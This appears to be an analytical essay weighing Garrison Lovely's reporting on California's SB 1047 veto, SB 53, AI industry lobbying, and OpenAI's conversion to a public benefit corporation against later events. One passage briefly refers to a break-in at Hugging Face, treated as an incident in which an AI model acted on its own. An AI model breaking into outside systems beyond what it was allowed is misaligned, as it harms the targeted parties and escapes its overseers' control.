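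The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage. Before training a covered model, a developer would have to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan and publish a redacted copy. The developer would then have to test the model, and could not release it if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers would also have to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

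If a violation harmed people or property, or put the public in imminent danger, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model that had just crossed the cost threshold, the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also sue for damages, or ask a court to order a developer to comply before anything had gone wrong.

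The whistleblower section barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who reported concerns to the state. An employee needed only reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks had the same protection. Lovely also argued for a whistleblower law in an op-ed for The New York Times.

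### The opponents' claims

Lovely (2024) accused AI companies of hypocrisy in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, published in The Nation in August. He wrote that their leaders had asked for regulation and warned of extinction, yet no major AI company supported SB 1047. That was true when the article appeared. Google and Meta opposed the bill, OpenAI came out against it that week, and Anthropic would support it only if the legislature made extensive changes. Lovely was harsher about the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, saying its partners had "brazenly lied" about the bill's contents. Readers can check that charge against the bill's text, which changed during the summer.

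| Opponents' claim | The bill at the time | The bill as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must prove that their models can't cause disasters | "Reasonable assurance", explicitly less than certainty | Reasonable care |
| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | Perjury only for statements they knew were false | No perjury provision |
| The shutdown rule would kill open-source AI | Unclear about models outside the developer's control | Only models the developer controls |
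| The bill would burden startups | Covered very large fine-tuning runs, with no minimum cost | Fine-tuning had to cost more than $10 million |

The first claim was false and the second badly misleading. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) largely agreed, but was more careful than Lovely about open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, had written in Fortune that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open-source AI, since a developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers. A June amendment limited the rule to copies that the developer controlled. Another phrase in the bill still applied the rule to "a covered model" without that limit, and legislators fixed this only in the final version. So Li had some basis for worrying, and "lie" is the wrong word for this claim. Lovely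 rightly pointed out that Fortune's readers never learned that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her company.

Lovely also oversimplified how the bill would affect startups. He wrote that it applied only to models costing at least $100 million to train, but it also covered some fine-tuned versions. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) correctly complained that the draft set no minimum cost for those. But to be covered, they needed so much computing power that the firm itself could name only three existing models that had used as much, and few startups were going to reach that level soon.

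Andreessen Horowitz had better arguments. The most persuasive was that nobody had agreed on how to measure AI safety, so a developer couldn't know beforehand what a court would consider reasonable. Under the bill, courts would compare a developer's safety plan with those of its rivals, which doesn't help much if none of them knows what works. The firm also argued that only large companies could afford the lawyers, and that using AI to build weapons or attack computers was already a crime. It said governments normally regulate technology when it reaches customers, not while people are still developing it. It also thought the bill was unconstitutional because it would burden commerce in other states.

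Lovely gave these arguments little space in The Nation. A month later, in *Lies and deception*, which he wrote with Shakeel Hashim for Transformer, he acknowledged that Timothy Lee and Dean Ball had criticized the bill in good faith.

### Who killed the bill

The day after The Nation article, Lovely published a companion post, *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*. SB 1047 had passed the state Senate almost unopposed, and he concluded that the industry was counting on Governor Newsom to veto it, as eight California Democrats in Congress had just asked him to do. Amendments had meanwhile made most of the changes Anthropic wanted, and Lovely predicted that no other major AI company would support the result. According to Astral Codex Ten, Elon Musk's xAI did support it, so Lovely was wrong if xAI counts as major. Anthropic also came to favor the bill.

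Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it put strict requirements on even the most basic uses of a large model, without considering whether the use was risky.

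Lovely didn't believe these were the real reasons. In Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), he blamed "a tech industry pressure campaign" and mocked the argument about small models as a reason to regulate neither small models nor large ones. He gave evidence of the pressure in an op-ed for The Guardian. Andreessen Horowitz had hired lobbyists close to Newsom. One of its partners was the first to publish the letter from Congress, whose top three signers had taken more than $4 million from the industry over their careers. Nancy Pelosi then cited both the letter and Li's article when she came out against the bill, which Lovely thought "probably" doomed it. *Things I Learned Making the SB 1047 Documentary* traces the talking points along the same route.

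Some of the bill's opponents also gave investors credit for the veto. *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, which celebrates the veto, calls Marc Andreessen "influential", and Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*, described a16z's "winning crusade". The investors' campaign certainly happened, but Lovely had no source in Newsom's office, and no document, to show that it had changed the governor's mind. In an aside, he also gossiped that Pelosi might be clearing the way for her daughter to run against the bill's author, Scott Wiener.

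Lovely's polling evidence was better than critics acknowledged. Groups that supported the bill had paid for the California polls, but one of their pollsters worked with an opponent of the bill to test the arguments against it, and 62 percent of Californians still supported it.

### After the veto

Newsom's next decision supports Lovely's case. In 2025 he signed SB 53, another Wiener bill, which applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). He had objected to the same kind of size test a year earlier, so that can't have been his decisive objection.

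SB 53, the new law, requires much less of developers. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, developers must describe how they manage risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and report serious incidents within 15 days. Unlike SB 1047, it doesn't require them to be able to shut a model down, the California State Assembly's analysts noted. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections. This fits Lovely's view that the companies feared liability most, but the governor may simply have wanted a lighter law. OpenAI still opposed SB 53, while Anthropic supported it, according to *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025).

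The break-in at Hugging Face shows how the difference can matter. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had 72 hours to report a covered model that acted on its own in a way that "demonstrably" raised the risk of critical harm. To avoid reporting the break-in, OpenAI's lawyers would have had to argue that it didn't demonstrably raise that risk. According to the California State Assembly analysis, another late amendment to SB 53 limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Fortune concluded that no existing policy would have forced OpenAI to tell the public or any government about the hack.

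Many of SB 1047's opponents had said they wanted a federal law. Lovely doubted that Congress would pass one soon, and two years later Blumenthal was still promoting a bill to require independent audits. The Trump administration acted on its own. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes a voluntary program for giving the government early access to models. It also describes a step Lovely hadn't foreseen, the Commerce Department's use of export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

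New York passed its own safety law, the RAISE Act, over the objections of trade groups representing Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections), then targeted the law's sponsor, Alex Bores. Fortune (2025) reported that Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz were backing the group with $100 million. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million of their own, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn't Like the Attention Its Co-Founder's Political Donations Are Getting*. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) describes their support as personal and denies that the company directs the group or has given money to any super PAC.

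Lovely argued on Obsolete in September 2026 that almost nobody in Washington believes this. Most of his evidence came from other reporters. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, took part in the first conversations about Leading the Future, and WIRED reported that he "helped set up" the group but is no longer involved in running it. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* found that one of the group's operatives had called OpenAI a "corporate funder" with "a say". Given the company's flat denial, this evidence isn't enough to show that OpenAI itself paid. Lovely also didn't show that OpenAI ordered any of the dirty tricks he described, such as a pitch to pay influencers $5,000 per video to warn about Chinese AI. But two of OpenAI's top executives helped create the group, and one of them is a major donor.

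He concluded that OpenAI's leaders want to kill regulation by "any means necessary" and keep their distance mainly so that their own employees won't feel responsible. The second part is plausible, since Transformer reported that employees had pressed Lehane about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May and were pleased with the statement that followed. But Lovely's claim in the post's title, that only OpenAI's employees seem to believe the denials, was too sweeping. Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven employees had given more than $215,000 to a rival super PAC.

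### Anthropic

Lovely's coverage of Anthropic is a good test of whether he goes easy on his own side, because Anthropic is the leading AI company closest to the safety advocates, whose movement helps pay for his newsletter. He had already criticized the company for trying to weaken SB 1047. In May 2025 he reported on Obsolete that it had released a model it classified as risky without meeting requirements it had promised to meet.

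Anthropic released the model, Claude Opus 4, with the third level of protections on its own scale because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. In 2023 the company had promised to work out how it would recognize a model at the fourth level before training one at the third, and Lovely was right that it hadn't fully done so. But Anthropic had publicly rewritten the policy in October 2024, seven months before the release. The new version required it only to check that a model didn't need the next level of protection, and the company said Opus 4 had passed that check. A reader could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had followed its policy and that the policy was easy to change.

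In July 2025 Lovely wrote that a class action over pirated books could bankrupt Anthropic. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work when the infringement is willful. For the roughly 500,000 books the settlement eventually covered, damages could have ranged from $375 million to $75 billion, so the danger was real. Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and the settlement won final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026). That November the company went public and raised about $81 billion, more than fifty times the settlement, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

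## OpenAI's for-profit conversion and Lovely's four predictions

OpenAI has also been preparing for a stock market listing. It first replaced a structure its founders had designed to limit what shareholders could earn. Lovely covered the change for about a year in his newsletter, Obsolete, and in May 2025 made four predictions about how it would turn out.

### From profit caps to ordinary shares

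OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. By 2019 its executives thought they couldn't raise enough money that way, so they created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. The company's operating agreement put its mission, ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". If OpenAI built AGI, the nonprofit would decide what to do with it.

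OpenAI also capped investors' profits. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything beyond that. The caps would matter only if OpenAI became enormously profitable, but its leaders thought AGI might make that happen. Altman said in 2020 that OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that one group of investors shouldn't have it.

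In December 2024 OpenAI said it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. The PBC would run everything, while the nonprofit did charity work in health care, education and science. Investors wanted the change, and those who had put in $6.6 billion that October could ask for it back if OpenAI didn't convert within two years. A later funding round carried similar terms, and by May 2025 the sum at stake had reached $26.6 billion.

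The attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee charities in their states, and either could have gone to court to stop the plan. After talks with both, OpenAI announced on May 5, 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. On October 28 the attorneys general said they would not object to a revised plan, and OpenAI completed the conversion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group that had asked them to block it, compares the old structure, the first proposal and the outcome:

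| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the business | None | Appoints directors, can remove them, can halt releases |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Majority of independent directors | Yes | Not required | Required |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2% of the equity and all profits above the caps | About 9–19% of the equity | 26% of the equity and a right to more shares |

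### What Lovely added

In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt the conversion while Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was pending. Musk had cofounded OpenAI and donated tens of millions of dollars to it, and he said he did so on the understanding that it would remain a nonprofit. Most news outlets called the ruling a defeat for him. Lovely read all 16 pages for Obsolete and found that the judge considered it a "toss-up" whether Musk had standing, meaning the right to bring the case. If he did, she saw nothing unfair in freezing OpenAI's structure until a quick trial. She also stressed that the attorneys general certainly had standing. Lovely's analysis of this public document was more accurate than the headlines, but the ruling did not prove to be "the most substantial obstacle" to OpenAI's plans, as he thought it might.

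The next month he obtained a 25-page letter urging the attorneys general to intervene. More than 30 people had signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart. They argued that no price could make up for losing control of a company that might build AGI. Lovely had the letter early, but it became public the same day he wrote about it, so he can't claim a scoop. *Reporting on OpenAI's restructuring* labels the story "Breaking" and keeps "Exclusive" for one in May.

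He also had professional ties to people he was writing about. Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* discloses that the Omidyar Network, where he was then a Reporter in Residence, funded the organization of one of the letter's main authors. In 2022, he had also been a media consultant for Longview Philanthropy, where another main author, the former OpenAI employee Page Hedley, had recently worked.

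Lovely's clearest scoop came in May. On May 15 OpenAI's lawyers wrote a 13-page letter defending the revised plan to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. A leader of a coalition of California nonprofits forwarded it to Lovely, who published the details two days later in Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. The lawyers conceded that the PBC's directors would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. Under the old structure the mission came first, and a nonprofit's power to fire directors doesn't change their legal duties while they serve. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, seemed unworried by the promise of nonprofit control. Its finance chief said that from its perspective "nothing has really changed".

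Lovely made too much of two other details. The lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because of OpenAI's structure, and he thought this directly contradicted a Bloomberg report that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed. But a round can be oversubscribed even after many investors decline. He also thought the letter settled whether the nonprofit could fire the PBC's directors. WIRED had already reported that the nonprofit could, according to Transformer's *Who will ‘control’ OpenAI?*, published about a week earlier.

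On the day of the conversion, Lovely obtained the PBC's new charter, which OpenAI had filed with the state of Delaware that day, and posted it online. The charter shows that his article was wrong to say the nonprofit had "sole authority to appoint and remove directors". As Not For Private Gain pointed out, shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though those other than the nonprofit can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

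### The four predictions

Lovely published his predictions on the day of OpenAI's May announcement, in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*. He graded the first three in October, in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

Lovely's first prediction was that the profit caps would disappear and investors would hold ordinary stock with no limit on their returns. He correctly marked this true, but it was hardly a prediction, because Altman had written that day that OpenAI was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock", and Transformer reported that week that the plan included ending the caps.

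The second prediction was that OpenAI wouldn't have to repay the $26.6 billion, because investors would accept the new plan in return for the end of the caps. Lovely also marked this true, noting that SoftBank had just approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment. The prediction was a little bolder than the first, since OpenAI hadn't said what would happen to the investors' rights, but investors had little reason to pull out of a company whose value was rising fast. His explanation of their motive is plausible, though SoftBank's approval doesn't prove it.

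Third, he expected the nonprofit to receive "tens of billions" for giving up the caps. This was the obvious guess, because the Financial Times had reported in January 2025 that the nonprofit would likely get about $30 billion, which was 9 to 19 percent of the company, depending on the valuation used. It got 26 percent, worth about $130 billion, so he marked himself wrong, which is strict but fair. His explanation, that OpenAI's valuation had "skyrocketed", is incomplete because the nonprofit's percentage had risen too. Lovely would have been right if only one of the two had risen. Even 19 percent of the October valuation of $500 billion would have been $95 billion, and 26 percent of the spring valuation of $300 billion would have been $78 billion.

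A further problem with both the prediction and the grade is that nobody has put a separate price on the caps. The nonprofit received the $130 billion in shares of the new company, not cash, in exchange for all its economic interests in the old one, not just the caps.

The fourth prediction was by far the boldest. Lovely thought the nonprofit would spend the money mostly on OpenAI services for nonprofits and governments, choosing groups that could make trouble for the company, such as California nonprofits. It was too early to tell in October 2025, but more than a year later the prediction looks wrong.

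The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, made its first large grants in December 2025. It gave $40.5 million to 208 American community groups, which could spend the money as they liked. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) listed technology training for young people, mental health support for veterans and AI literacy among their work. Another $9.5 million followed, mostly for health, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. In October 2026 the Foundation announced $50 million for 163 more nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) calls this fund "product-agnostic", meaning the groups may choose any AI tool or none.

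The Foundation's larger plans don't fit the prediction either. In March 2026, Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, promised in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation would invest at least $1 billion over the following year in curing diseases, the effects of AI on jobs, AI safety and community programs. The Foundation has also committed $25 billion, with no published deadline, to curing diseases and "AI resilience", which includes independent testing of AI models.

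Two programs come closer to what Lovely had in mind. The Foundation committed $100 million to a health coalition that will work with state health departments and use AI to find patients who have dropped out of treatment, starting with hepatitis C. In *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*, Anna Makanju, a former OpenAI vice president, describes this as part of a wider effort to equip nonprofits with AI tools. In October 2026, the Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation announced a joint $50 million program to help cities use advanced AI in public services. OpenAI could gain customers from both programs, but neither announcement says the money must be spent on its products.

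OpenAI has been spending its own money to attract government customers. Starting in October 2026, it dropped a $15 monthly license fee and halved usage costs for eligible federal, state, local and tribal bodies. Lovely was right that the company wanted them as customers, but he expected the nonprofit to pay. The grade for this prediction could still change, since even $1 billion is less than 1 percent of the Foundation's original stake.

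### What the nonprofit gave up

At the October 2025 valuation, the exchange looks good for the nonprofit. Its 26 percent of a $500 billion company was worth $130 billion. Its old stake of about 2 percent would have been worth $10 billion, plus the value of its right to profits above the caps. If OpenAI becomes only as successful as today's biggest companies, the nonprofit may well end up richer than it would have been without the exchange.

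Lovely is more concerned with what happens if OpenAI builds AGI and captures much of its value. He uses the economist Anton Korinek's estimates that AGI would be worth between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion worldwide. Under Korinek's assumptions about OpenAI's share, the company would be worth $30.9 trillion and the nonprofit's 26 percent about $8 trillion. Microsoft's stake, which was 27 percent or $135 billion at the conversion, would be worth about $8.3 trillion. Lovely says that under the caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1 percent of the total, or under $309 billion, and most of the $30.9 trillion would have gone to the nonprofit.

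This example leaves out dilution, which would shrink the nonprofit's percentage whenever OpenAI issued new shares. It also leaves out the warrant, a right to additional shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. The Information reported that they could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company reached $5 trillion, but that would make up for only a small part of what the nonprofit loses without the caps in Lovely's example.

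But the caps might have become less generous to the public over time. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap of 100 times would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, reaching about 620 times by 2035. OpenAI has never published the full terms, so outsiders can't calculate exactly what the nonprofit lost.

Altman argued that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many AGI companies. Lovely replied that if OpenAI no longer expected such profits, the caps would cost investors nothing, so there would be no reason to fight over them. His reply shows that investors thought large returns were possible, but it reveals little about how likely they thought those returns were, because even a small chance of losing trillions is worth some lobbying.

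### How much changed

Lovely wrote in October that OpenAI employees were happy about nonprofit control "despite how little had actually changed" from the original plan. Earlier in the same article, he called the new protections "modest but meaningful", which is the better judgment.

In May, Not For Private Gain had found that the revised plan still threatened five of six existing safeguards and would abolish the sixth, the profit caps. By October, the attorneys general had obtained 20 concessions. On safety and security questions, PBC directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. The company must also give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before weakening the nonprofit's rights and make its senior executives available to meet with their offices every quarter. Not For Private Gain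 called the result "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal but still said the conversion "plainly does not advance" OpenAI's mission.

The group regretted that the mission-first rule doesn't explicitly cover matters such as lobbying. It also saw little value in the power to appoint directors while nearly the same people sat on both boards. Lovely raised the related problem that the PBC needs a majority of independent directors but decides for itself who counts as independent. Altman, as an employee, doesn't qualify, and watchdog groups had documented possible conflicts of interest for three others. If those three didn't count either, only four of the eight directors would be independent, one short of a majority.

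OpenAI argued that it needed far more money to compete and that its unusual structure put investors off. Taylor said the nonprofit would keep control and now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago who signed the April letter, doubted that the structure put investors off, because a possible return of 100 times their money shouldn't discourage many of them.

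Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had wanted safety put ahead of profit, continued nonprofit control, and fair treatment of the nonprofit in the exchange. Her office spent a year on the review and hired an independent financial adviser, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The recapitalization came with enforceable promises that the December 2024 plan didn't contain.

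Lovely thought the law required OpenAI to prove that the conversion would advance its mission, and that the attorneys general had let it through for political reasons. Several legal experts had told him the law was on the critics' side. There was also good evidence of pressure: The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI executives discussed leaving California if they didn't get their way. But Lovely didn't show that this pressure changed either attorney general's decision. They may have settled for enforceable conditions because they thought they could lose in court.

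### Musk's trial

Musk's lawsuit was the last chance for a court to decide whether the conversion was legal. In October 2025 Lovely called the suit "the last real unknown", though he noted that investors weren't worried enough to hold back their money. The trial began in April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk wanted Altman off the board, the conversion undone and damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm. OpenAI answered that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk had known this.

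AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that on May 18 the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims. Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

Lovely's March 2025 article focused on standing, as the judge had, and didn't mention the filing deadline. It quoted a former OpenAI employee who put the chance of winning on the merits at "definitely over 75%" if Musk had standing, an estimate the trial never tested. By October Lovely was more realistic, writing that it had always been hard to imagine OpenAI and its investors not getting their way. He was right in March, however, that the attorneys general mattered more than Musk, since they won the changes that Musk couldn't.

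Musk dismissed the verdict as a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk loses his $134 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). It is unclear whether he has filed the appeal, and he would probably struggle to win it. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the judge saw the timing as a question of fact and thought the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

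### The safety committee's powers

Much of OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general depends on the Safety and Security Committee, which can order changes to a model or halt its release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee is not publicly known to have used this power since the conversion. It may have approved everything, or it may have settled its objections in private.

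The safety committee's membership has become stronger. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, was at first the only nonprofit director who didn't also sit on the PBC's board. The attorneys general required a second such director within a year, and in September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. He joined the safety committee and can attend PBC board meetings but can't vote at them. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* reported his warning that the AI industry, including OpenAI, isn't on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

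In 2025, Not For Private Gain called for adding an independent director with relevant expertise, and Christiano's appointment meets that test. The group also wanted the committee to have full-time staff, and asked OpenAI to publish a September 2024 document that apparently defines the committee's powers. It worried that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed, because the nonprofit gets more shares if the company grows tenfold in 15 years. The committee can't stop a danger it hasn't heard about, so a more immediate test is when OpenAI told it of the company's 2026 security breaches, which Senator Blumenthal has asked about.
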